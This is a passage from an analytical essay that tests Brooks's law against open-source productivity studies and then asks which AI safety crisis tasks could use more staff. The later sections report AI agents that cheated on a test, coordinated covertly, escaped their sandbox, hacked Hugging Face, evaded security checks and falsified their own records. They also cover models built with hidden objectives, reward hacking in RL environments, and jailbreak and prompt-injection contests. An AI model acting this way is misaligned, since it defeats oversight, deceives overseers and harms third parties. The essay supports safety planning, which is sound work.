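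How output is measured probably matters less than how a team is defined. Scholtes and colleagues found a decline whether they measured commits or characters, and Sornette and colleagues found faster growth in both commits and lines of code.

By 2019, Maillart and Sornette had narrowed their claim. They wrote that output grew faster than team size only up to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that the results of Scholtes and colleagues might well be right for larger projects. If so, the two groups had studied different kinds of projects and could both be right.

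### Attempts to settle the dispute

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation with a more balanced sample, though not independently, since Scholtes and both of his earlier co-authors took part. About four-fifths of the active projects in their database had eight or fewer developers, so a random sample would have consisted mostly of tiny teams. Instead, they sorted projects into ten groups by size, from 2 to 1,711 developers, and chose between 6 and 27 from each, 201 in total. The sample excluded Linux, Raymond's main example, because of a technical problem with its records.

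One study measured output over 42-week periods in eight ways, from the number of commits to the complexity of the code changed. On all eight measures, output per person fell as teams grew. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, a team twice as large produced 22 to 30 percent less per person, but 40 to 56 percent more in total. Without the adjustment for collaboration, the results imply a loss of 13 to 21 percent per person. This smaller loss is probably closer to what a manager would see, because doubling a team also changes who works with whom.

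Team size alone explained no more than 11 percent of the variation between observations. Among small teams, output per person varied by a factor of about 10,000, so a manager learns very little about a team's productivity from its size.

Gote and colleagues also suggested how a researcher could get the opposite result from small projects. Among teams of up to about 50 developers, people in larger teams edit the code of more colleagues, and teams whose members do this tend to produce more per person. A researcher who ignores this pattern may attribute the extra output to team size.

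In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested the effect of the choice of projects by reproducing the results of both original studies, then applying each group's method to the other group's projects. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than team size.

| Method | Projects chosen by Sornette and colleagues | Projects chosen by Scholtes and colleagues |
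|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, corrected | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, corrected | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The result clearly depends more on the method than on the projects. A researcher who applied Sornette's method to Scholtes's large projects found that output per person rises in nearly all of them as they grow. The same researcher found that it falls in most of Sornette's small projects when measured with Scholtes's method.

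The corrections in the table remove one bias from each method. Sornette's group divided each project into 250-day periods and averaged the results, but left out periods in which the link between team size and output wasn't statistically significant. Periods in which extra developers made little difference rarely pass that test, so the average was too high. Scholtes's group counted everything from a project's first day. Many projects begin when one or two people upload code they wrote earlier, perhaps over years, which makes these small teams look far more productive than they were. Gut and Goldman corrected for this by leaving out the first 330 days.

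Even with both corrections, output grows faster than team size in about 85 percent of all the projects by one method and 37 percent by the other. The corrected methods still define a team over different periods, five days in one and 295 in the other, which may well explain much of the remaining gap. Gut and Goldman only partly examined these time windows.

Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, examined another possible source of error, the software that researchers use to extract data from project records. They repeated the main analysis of Gote and colleagues on ten of the original projects, using four tools. With every tool and on all three measures they tried, output per person fell as teams grew.

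The size of the fall in output per person was much less certain. Part of the original program was missing, so Hoess and colleagues rebuilt it with help from one of its authors. For the same ten projects, the original data imply that doubling a team reduces functions changed per person by about 30 percent. With the rebuilt program, the figure was 46 to 48 percent, depending on the tool. On a third measure, an estimate of the mental effort behind the code, output per person fell by more than half, so the larger team produced less in total.

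For coordination alone to make Brooks's law true, output per person would have to fall by more than half when a team doubles. Gote and colleagues found nothing close to that in their full sample. But all these replications used the long window, which includes one-time visitors as team members, so they can't settle whether Scholtes's definition of a team is a good one.

Industrial data don't show a clear pattern either. Gut and Goldman summarize an analysis of company projects by Lavazza and colleagues, which found no statistically significant economies or diseconomies of scale in most groups of projects. The exceptions included Java and Visual Basic, where larger projects were more efficient than smaller ones, and the older language PL/I, where they were less efficient.

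### Growth and quality at Cisco

Brooks predicted that adding people late would make the product worse as well as later. Meneely, Rotella and Williams (2011), in *Does Adding Manpower Also Affect Quality?*, looked for the predicted drop in quality in five years of records from a large Cisco networking product. Between 244 and 390 people changed its code in any eight-month period. In every period, at least 49 of them were new to the product, and at one point 118 were, about a third of the team.

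Meneely and colleagues traced 23 new files in which customers later found faults. The first complaint came after nine months on average, and never in less than four. To allow for this delay, they compared each month's failures per hour of use with the state of the team 4 to 12 months earlier.

Periods with a large team or many newcomers led to fewer failures later, but periods when the number of newcomers rose from month to month led to more. Meneely and colleagues suggest that a team that takes in three people every month learns how much teaching to plan for, whereas if the number keeps rising, a plan based on the previous month always allows too little.

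They therefore recommend steady hiring. If a manager wants twelve more people within three months, they would rather she added four each month than two, then four, then six. The steady plan also brings people in sooner, so by the end of the third month the newcomers have spent 24 person-months on the project instead of 20.

The finding about large teams may only reflect the product's age. The team grew over the same five years in which the product improved, and products often become more reliable as they get older. The finding about accelerating growth is harder to explain this way, because acceleration went up and down. However, acceleration alone explained only 19 percent of the variation in failures, and the study covered one product at one company. Each eight-month period also overlapped almost completely with the next, so the study has far fewer independent observations than monthly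 figures.

Meneely and colleagues combined the number of newcomers, its acceleration and the separation between departments into one model, which explained 66 percent of the variation in the failure rate. With other assumptions about the delay before customers notice faults, the figure fell to as little as 21 percent. They also report that the failure rate fell inside the model's 95 percent prediction range in 38 months out of 40. That is 95 percent of the months, which is how often a correctly calculated range should contain the result, even if it is too wide to be useful.

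The result is still a warning for managers of late projects, because a rescue nearly always involves a sudden burst of hiring. Adding everyone at once is better for the finish date, but it also increases staff faster than any other hiring plan. If the Cisco pattern holds elsewhere, the project may finish earlier but have more faults that customers don't find until months after delivery.

### What this means for each exception

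The open-source results allow a rough estimate of e for Brooks's example, in which a team grows from three people to five. If output per person falls with team size as Gote and colleagues found before adjusting for collaboration, the larger team keeps 84 to 90 percent of its nominal output. The newcomers then help if the repartitioning loss is below about 1.4 to 2 person-months, compared with 3 if coordination did not reduce output. With no repartitioning loss, they need at most 1.8 months to break even instead of 1.5.

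Adding people late can therefore still speed up a project with enough time left, even after a realistic loss to coordination. We don't know whether this holds after counting the work a team loses when it divides a job again, because none of these researchers measured that loss. Averaging output over 42 weeks also makes it impossible to see a newcomer's first unproductive weeks.

Some evidence suggests that it helps if the work divides cleanly. Gote and colleagues found that, on all eight measures, people produced less in teams where a larger share of their editing was of other people's code. This is what we would expect from Parnas's argument for modules. However, people may also edit each other's code a lot because it is in bad shape and everybody is repairing it. The Cisco data suggest a drawback to separation, since failures rose after periods in which departments had kept more to themselves.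 Meneely and colleagues didn't conclude that separation is always bad, because Cisco's departments were fairly separate throughout. But a boundary that saves newcomers from learning their neighbours' code also leaves fewer people who might notice mistakes in it.

The records are of little use for judging independent tasks because none of the researchers separated these from other work. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) names growing coordination as one cause of the decline that Scholtes and colleagues found, even though open-source contributors largely choose their own tasks. Its evidence is that developers in larger teams more often had to revise code others had written, which means their tasks weren't independent.

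The exception for newcomers who already know the work is also largely untested. In their Cisco study, Meneely and colleagues counted anyone who hadn't changed the product's code before as new, whether that person was a recent graduate or had spent ten years on a related product. They hoped to separate the two groups in later work.

Sornette and colleagues offer indirect support for Berkun's view that it matters who joins. One of their explanations for faster growth is that a few developers do most of the work in open-source projects, so a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If so, most people who join contribute little, but an occasional one contributes an enormous amount. However, volunteers differ in available hours as well as ability, and a company that hires people full time removes much of the difference in hours.

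## Which AI safety tasks in a crisis could be shared among more people

The teams in these records all had software to deliver. People who work on AI safety try to find and prevent ways that AI systems could cause serious harm. They test models, study why models behave as they do, train them to behave better, and secure the computers they run on. In a crisis, somebody has found a dangerous behaviour or capability, and the developer has days to months to understand it, contain it and decide what to do next. This takes several kinds of work at once, and extra people would help with some more than others.

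As with software, whether adding people speeds up a task depends on whether the work can be divided, whether somebody must fit the results together, and how much a newcomer has to know. The required knowledge matters especially in a crisis, which may be over before newcomers have finished learning.

### Searching for failures

Developers look for a model's weaknesses by red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. Some developers do this through large public programmes, which shows that the work can use many people.

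*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to get past them. Everyone had the same ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer them all. Anthropic counted 183 active participants. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none of them got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

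The participants didn't need to know how Anthropic had built the classifiers, and they could work without talking to each other. Another model graded the answers against a list of expected points. But one report looked like a complete success until Anthropic investigated and found that a fault in the surrounding software had let participants see a little more text after the classifier flagged an answer. Someone who knew the system had to explain the fault, although an outsider could find it.

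Anthropic then opened a challenge to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams won a total of $55,000, one of them for a universal jailbreak, which the earlier, smaller group never found. However, the public attacked a later version of the system that refused fewer harmless requests, so the number of people may not explain the difference.

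Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs bigger contests with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Participants attack AI agents, which are models that can act on their own through tools such as email. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts between March 8 and April 6, 2025, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. A later contest had 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

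In the later contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the searchers were evidently not running out of ways to succeed, and more searchers would have found more. But many successes were nearly the same. One group of 63 almost identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios. Four of the five groups of attacks that worked most widely each came from a single person, and Dziemian and colleagues think a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Extra searchers therefore help partly because one of them may be exceptional. Since nobody knows beforehand who that will be, there is good reason to let many people try.

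Somebody also has to judge what the searchers find. Participants in the later contest submitted 67,634 attacks for judging. Judging them by hand at five minutes each would have taken about 5,600 hours, or 47 people working full-time for the three weeks of the contest. Instead, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a model also scored whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. In the 2025 contest, automated judges also ruled first, and government experts looked at a case only when an appeal required it.

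Automated judging works because the organizers decide in advance what counts as a failure. If a crisis involves a new kind of behaviour, someone who understands it must first write the scenarios and the rules for judging them. The rest can be ready beforehand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the Gray Swan contest between late 2025 and August 2026, so a platform and a crowd that knows how to use it already exist.

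Large crowds also create some extra work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes later tests with much the same design, excludes participants whose requests the classifiers refused 5 percent of the time or less, because they might have joined for reasons other than red teaming. A developer also may not want to give strangers any access to a dangerous model. The 2025 contest included some unreleased models with their names hidden, but sharing a model that had just broken into another company's computers would be riskier.

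### Reading the records of the Hugging Face incident

That happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a particular weakness in a program into a working attack. Some of its tasks were probably impossible, and when agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat.

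In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. On June 26, agents took control of Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After Artifactory failed on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on July 7.

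On July 8, agents reached the internet through another weakness in Artifactory and set up a new message board. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, linked it to the attack on July 20, and told the public on July 21.

OpenAI then investigated what the agents had done and why. It also brought in three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

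The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent thought and did. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, so to read every transcript, each of them would have had to read about 72 a day. Even 1,300 people reading one transcript each would have needed more than a week, and each would have known about only one agent.

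The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. This work divides very well because one search doesn't have to wait for another. Checking the results was harder. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and some of their mistakes went unnoticed for a while. The investigators needed a lot of context to understand a single message or line of reasoning, so they often had to trust the analysis.

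More people could have helped with the checking, provided they already knew the incident well. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, but had no time to read and use much of the final analysis from three of them. Two of these were about how the agents worked together, and the third was about how they evaded security checks. Another investigator could have taken over these three. They could also have divided the work by some of the seven questions OpenAI had agreed to let them study, such as which models were involved and what instructions those models had received.

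The history of the attack was much harder to divide. To understand it, the investigators had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, and they couldn't do this properly until they had most of the transcripts. They also learned only on their last visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A reader who knew only her own batch of transcripts might have taken a false entry for a real one.

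Much of the delay came from waiting for data. Wijk and colleagues originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI, on July 30 and 31. They started with about 80 transcripts and received the full contents of the message board late on the second day. On their second visit, on August 5 and 6, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity. They didn't get a nearly complete set until the third visit, on August 15 and 16, and they published their report on August 26. Ten more investigators on the first visit would mostly have reached the wrong conclusions sooner or had to wait for the data too.

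The outsiders also took up OpenAI staff's time. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth, and other staff had to assemble the data and review drafts. This work counts as mentoring load in the break-even condition, and it fell on staff who were still investigating the incident. The three outsiders were already experts in how AI agents misbehave, and investigators without that background would probably have needed much more of the researchers' time.

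### Auditing a model

An investigator who already knows what a model did may still need to know what it is trying to achieve. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find this out. They trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams that knew nothing about the objective or the training then had three days to investigate the model.

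Three of the four teams found the objective. They searched the training data, questioned the model and examined its internal workings. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

The experiment is encouraging for anyone who wants to bring in outsiders during a crisis, because most of the teams got the answer in three days even though the auditors had never seen the model before. They already knew the methods well, so they needed to learn only about this one model. There were too few teams to show how much access matters, but the results do suggest that a developer should arrange access to the training data and the model's internals before adding more auditors.

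The experiment supports using several teams to improve the odds of getting an answer by a deadline. It doesn't show that four teams finish sooner than one, because the teams competed instead of dividing the audit among themselves. If two teams each independently have a 75 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 percent. In practice the chances won't be independent, because teams with the same tools tend to miss the same things.

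Combining the results was also easier than it would be in a real crisis, because the organizers knew the answer. If two teams audit a suspicious model and only one reports a hidden objective, someone who understands the model at least as well as the auditors do has to review the evidence from both. If neither team finds anything, a third may still be worth adding, but the developer can't tell whether the model is safe or the methods are too weak.

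### Securing the computers

Security work can be split into separate tasks where the computer systems are already modular. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set out to restrict network connections, isolate the environments in which models run code, strengthen shared services and expand monitoring. Different engineers can do much of this at the same time. Some smaller jobs, such as cancelling stolen passwords or warning another company that its passwords are on the internet, are almost independent.

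The trouble in July came through Artifactory, a shared service that was supposed to give agents software packages without giving them internet access. Many separate tests relied on it. OpenAI closed the known route in early July, but the agents found another within days. An engineer can do a good job on one service and still leave a way around it, so somebody also has to test the assembled system. That testing is the part of Brooks's schedule where adding people helps least.

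OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. This would make it easier to use extra engineers. If one team controls the network and another isolates the machines, and each assumes that the other may fail, neither has to know every detail of the other's design. They still have to agree on what legitimate research needs, or they may block each other's work.

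A newcomer may know network security well but still has to learn which tests need which connections. Outside specialists can start sooner if they check finished work instead of changing the system. OpenAI, for example, had the security company CrowdStrike validate its main findings.

### Retraining and retesting

Retraining can't properly begin until someone has an idea of what went wrong, and nobody can test the corrected model until retraining is finished. How long retraining takes depends mainly on computers. More people can prepare training examples or write tests while they wait, but they can't make the training run finish sooner.

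Testing the new model is easy to divide among more people, for the same reasons that searching for failures is. But if the testers find another problem, the whole sequence starts again. Suppose the developer needs three rounds, each with ten days of training and four of testing, for a total of 42 days. Adding enough testers to halve the testing time would save two days a round, or six in all.

With enough computers, the developer could instead train three different corrections at once. If one of them works, the job takes 14 days. Extra people help much more this way, but only if the staff can think of three good corrections before seeing any results. When they try corrections one at a time, they often learn from the first failure what to try next.

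A developer may be able to reduce the danger by putting the model behind better safeguards while the slower work goes on. After the incident, OpenAI found in preliminary tests that agents' tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. This change needs no retraining, but it doesn't correct the model, and the new arrangement needs testing too.

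### Deciding whether to resume or release

When the tests are finished, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to restart the work or release the model. Staff can gather the evidence separately, but whoever decides has to weigh all of it together, because a model can pass every security test and still be unsafe due to a problem the auditors found. If ten more people join the meeting, they all have to read the same documents, and there are more pairs of people who may disagree.

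More reviewers might well improve the decision, and an outsider may notice what the staff have stopped seeing. This is worth some delay, but adding reviewers doesn't speed up the decision.

Stopping a test is easier to share among more people than restarting it. One person with the authority to stop a test can do so when she sees something alarming, without understanding everything else. To restart it safely, somebody has to know that every serious problem has an answer. On June 27 the people on call saw signs of trouble, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board until later. More staff on call would have made little difference if they had given the same advice.

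OpenAI has since made pausing the default when its monitoring system raises one of the most severe alarms. The staff it alerts may end the experiment, and the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping therefore no longer requires a long discussion. OpenAI is also spelling out who may approve a restart. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees its safety practices, so the final decision still passes through a few people.

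### Inventing new methods

Sometimes existing methods aren't good enough, and a crisis calls for new research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that some of the research needed to make AI safe takes serial time. One person or a small group has to develop each idea before building the next one on it, and adding researchers can't replace the years this takes. Soares therefore objected to safety work that also speeds up AI development. Such work may add progress that many people could have made in parallel, but it leaves less time for the serial research.

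If he is right, hiring many people quickly in a crisis does little to speed up the most important research. Suppose a method requires four discoveries, each of which takes three months and makes sense only after the previous one. Twenty people would still need about a year, however well they worked together. The argument is hard to test because nobody can say beforehand how many such steps a problem has. Someone may also find a way to reach the fourth discovery without the first three.

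The case for many parallel attempts starts from this same uncertainty. If nobody knows which approach will work, it is better for a different team to try each one, because trying them in turn is slow. Suppose each approach has a 10 percent chance of working within six months. If ten teams each try a different one, and the approaches are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Often the approaches won't be independent. If there is an even chance that all ten share a mistake that would make them fail, and each still has a 10 percent chance overall, the figure drops to about 45 percent, which is still far better than one team's 10 percent.

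The contests for red teamers give some support for parallel attempts, since the attacks that worked most widely came mainly from individuals. But contestants found out quickly whether an attack had worked, while a new safety method can look successful for months and then fail on a more capable model. Parallel research is most useful when researchers have an easy and reliable test for identifying good ideas, and in AI safety they often still lack one.

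Both sides could be right about different problems, and economists can express a position between them. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) made the rate of new discoveries proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, λ (lambda). If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is less than 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work.

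| λ | Progress when staff doubles | Staff needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |

No value of λ is agreed for AI safety research. The open-source records that Gote and colleagues studied imply a λ of about 0.5 to 0.64 among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, and about 0.66 to 0.8 without that adjustment. Those figures describe changes to code, and ideas could be more or less prone to duplication.

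The exponent also leaves out the effects of people joining late, because it compares large and small groups after everybody has settled in. Suppose ten researchers are working on a problem and ten more join, who need three months to learn it and each take up half of a colleague's time until then. Even if nobody has to divide the work again, the group takes 5.4 months to catch up with where it would have been without the newcomers if λ is 0.7, and 7.7 months if it is 0.4. A crisis that lasts a few months would end before then. The same ten people would have helped a great deal if they had joined a year earlier.

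### From one task to the next

The table gives a rough judgement of each task. The last column assumes that the newcomer already has the general skills for the job.

| Task | Does it divide? | Must somebody fit the results together? | What must a newcomer learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for failures | Very well | A little, to judge reports and remove duplicates | Very little |
| Reading records | Well, once the records are complete | Yes, to reconstruct events | A lot about the incident |
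| Auditing a model | Partly, and several teams can try at once | Yes, if their findings differ | Something about the model, with access to its internals |
| Securing computers | Well, where systems are already modular | Yes, by testing the whole system | A lot about the systems |
| Retraining and retesting | Testing does, but the steps must follow in order | Yes, in one corrected model | A lot about how the developer trains the model |
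| Deciding to resume or release | No | The decision consists of this | Nearly everything important |
| Inventing new methods | Partly, if there are several promising approaches | Sometimes, when one idea builds on another | Often months of background |

These tasks also depend on each other. Suppose a developer needs eight days to search its records for the cause of a problem, ten to retrain the model, six to retest it and two to decide whether to release it. The sequence takes 26 days. Meanwhile, its engineers need 20 days to secure the computers.

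Now suppose that extra people who already know the work cut the reading to five days and the retesting to three. The developer can then release the model after 20 days instead of 26. Reading or testing even faster wouldn't save more time, because securing the computers also takes until day 20. Even if more engineers then sped up the security work, the release couldn't come before day 12, because the retraining and the decision alone take 12 days.

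## Who could be added in an AI safety crisis, and how soon they would be useful

The extra people who shortened that release already knew the work. In a real crisis, the people added would come from other parts of the company, outside organizations or government, and most would have something to learn before they could help. Some of the added workers might be AI agents. The developer can give them all more time by pausing the work that creates the danger.

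### How long the 2026 pauses lasted

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it used the two weeks to harden its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring.

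OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which doesn't say when the hold began. If the hold began on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it lasted 39 days. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

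Anthropic had its own incidents, in which its models got into real computer systems during security tests. The company then paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). (An environment is the simulated setting of a training task and the rules for scoring it.) By August 31 most of the training had resumed, though some environments were waiting for human review. In April, before any of this, Anthropic had frozen all changes to its production environments for about a month.

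The longest of these pauses began in November, when Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model until January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the delay would last at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that determine how it operates. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

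None of these pauses stopped all work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the delay. If that research produces better training methods, the new safeguards will have to work on a more capable model, so a six-week pause may give the safety staff less than six weeks' advantage.

Understanding what went wrong can also take longer than a pause. On August 31, Anthropic still hadn't established whether its models had known they were on the real internet or had ignored signs of it. People who join an investigation like this may have longer than the pause to become useful.

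### Ten more people on a team of twenty

A hypothetical case shows how much the length of a pause matters. Suppose 10 people join 20 experienced people working on a crisis. Each newcomer takes up a quarter of an experienced person's time while learning. Redividing the work takes 10 person-weeks, and the larger team loses 5 percent of its nominal output to coordination.

With eight weeks left, the original team would do 160 person-weeks of work. If the newcomers need two weeks to learn, the enlarged team would do 35 person-weeks in those two weeks and 171 in the other six. Repartitioning the work would take 10 person-weeks, leaving 196, which is 36 more than the original team would do. The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

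| Time left | Newcomers' learning time | Kind of task | Original team | Enlarged team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 2 weeks | Connected | 160 | 196 | +36 |
| 8 weeks | 12 weeks | Connected | 160 | 130 | −30 |
| 3 weeks | 2 weeks | Connected | 60 | 53.5 | −6.5 |
| 3 weeks | 2 weeks | Independent | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| 5 weeks | 2 weeks | Connected | 100 | 110.5 | +10.5 |

The work is in person-weeks. For independent tasks, nothing goes on repartitioning or coordination.

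With eight weeks left, newcomers help only if they reach full output within about five weeks. Those who need twelve weeks to learn produce nothing before the deadline, and teaching them uses up 20 person-weeks on top of the repartitioning loss.

The last row shows the effect of a two-week pause announced when the developer has three weeks left. The pause changes the ten newcomers' net contribution from a loss of 6.5 person-weeks to a gain of 10.5. A manager who has turned down help may therefore need to reconsider when the deadline moves.

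The two-week pause alone also gives the original team 40 more person-weeks, slightly more than the ten newcomers would have added in eight weeks. If a developer with eight weeks left gets both the pause and the newcomers, the team does 93 more person-weeks of work than with neither. This is more than the two separate gains combined, because the newcomers are already trained when the extra weeks begin.

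But a company that pauses loses ground to its competitors. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company may lose less by moving ten people than by stopping training for two weeks.

The next table applies the same case to the pauses of 2026. For each pause, it gives the longest the ten newcomers could take to learn the work and still add something before the pause ended, if they joined on the first day.

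| Pause | Length | Limit for connected tasks | Limit for independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 2 days | 9 days |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | 2 weeks | 4 to 5 days | 11 days |
| Anthropic's freeze on changes, April | About a month | 17 days | 24 days |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | At least 6 weeks | 26 days | 34 days |

Hardly anyone learns a company's computer systems in two days, so in the shorter pauses newcomers could have helped only with tasks that were nearly independent or that they already knew how to do. In a six-week pause, a manager can consider people who need three weeks of training.

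These limits assume that training resumes on a date fixed in advance. If the developer instead resumes only when the safeguards are ready, extra people help only if they make the safeguards ready sooner. Suppose the 20 experienced people could finish in two weeks on their own. Adding ten newcomers who take two weeks to learn the work would lengthen the pause by about four days. If the original team would need six weeks on its own, adding the newcomers would shorten the pause by almost five days.

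A pause can also hinder the people it is meant to help. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Safety researchers often need to run models that way to study their behavior. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new, secure environments first. On August 18, however, a significant number of jobs involving its next model, Astra, were still waiting, and adding researchers doesn't help a study that can't start.

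### Staff from elsewhere in the company

A developer can get help fastest from its own employees, who already have contracts and computers and know their colleagues. Anthropic has done this on a large scale. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the transfer of about 150 product engineers alongside the summer's pauses, but Anthropic says the effort began in early April, well before the incidents it disclosed in July.

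Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many AI agents that the usual access controls were no longer suitable. The product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

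By then, Anthropic's staff had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data. They had also retired old infrastructure and shared services. Anthropic doesn't say which of these jobs the product engineers did. But many of the jobs involve changing one service at a time, and an engineer who helped build a service can probably secure it with little teaching.

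That may be how the company absorbed so many people. If each newcomer had taken up a quarter of an experienced person's time, as in the invented case, teaching 150 of them would have taken the full time of 37 or 38 security specialists. Either Anthropic had that many to spare or most of the engineers needed much less help.

We can't tell how much sooner the work was finished with the added engineers, because Anthropic doesn't estimate how long its security staff would have needed alone or say how long the engineers took to become useful. The teams met the exit criteria, which the company had set for itself. The effort also lasted two or three months, much longer than any of the pauses allowed.

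Anthropic admits the effort also overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organizations ran. Anthropic monitored some risky evaluations as they ran, but generally only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. The incidents it disclosed in July happened in an outside organization's test environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake, so more engineers working on internal systems would not have prevented them.

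In November, Anthropic began a second transfer, this time of people whose work was closer to the problem. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than a hundred others were following, including some senior technical leaders. Someone who has spent a year building RL environments already knows most of what she needs to find the faults in them.

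For the purposes of Brooks's law, this was an early addition. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and the staff had at least six weeks before pretraining began. There are no results yet on how well it worked.

### Owners who fix, reviewers who judge

A pause in usual work can also free people who need almost no teaching. Before its freeze in April, for example, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, and many were open to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. During the freeze, Anthropic asked owners to test and repair their own environments, while the specialist teams rebuilt the software that ran them all.

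This arrangement avoids most of the overhead in the break-even condition. An owner already knows her environment, nobody has to divide the work again, and each repair is an independent task.

OpenAI's recovery in July was similar. Its staff set up a secure shared system for running code, then reviewed each paused job to decide whether it could resume. Extra people could do some of this review in parallel once that system was ready.

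The judging was harder to divide among more people. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one, and by the spring faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or repair them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of the environments in its production mix and required every repaired one to pass a new review. Even so, some reviewers dismissed real faults as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

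Adding inexperienced reviewers might shorten such a queue but lead to more real faults being dismissed. The extra reviewers would look productive, because a wrongly dismissed flag leaves the queue as quickly as a correctly dismissed one. Anthropic has responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which makes the judgement more reliable but probably slower.

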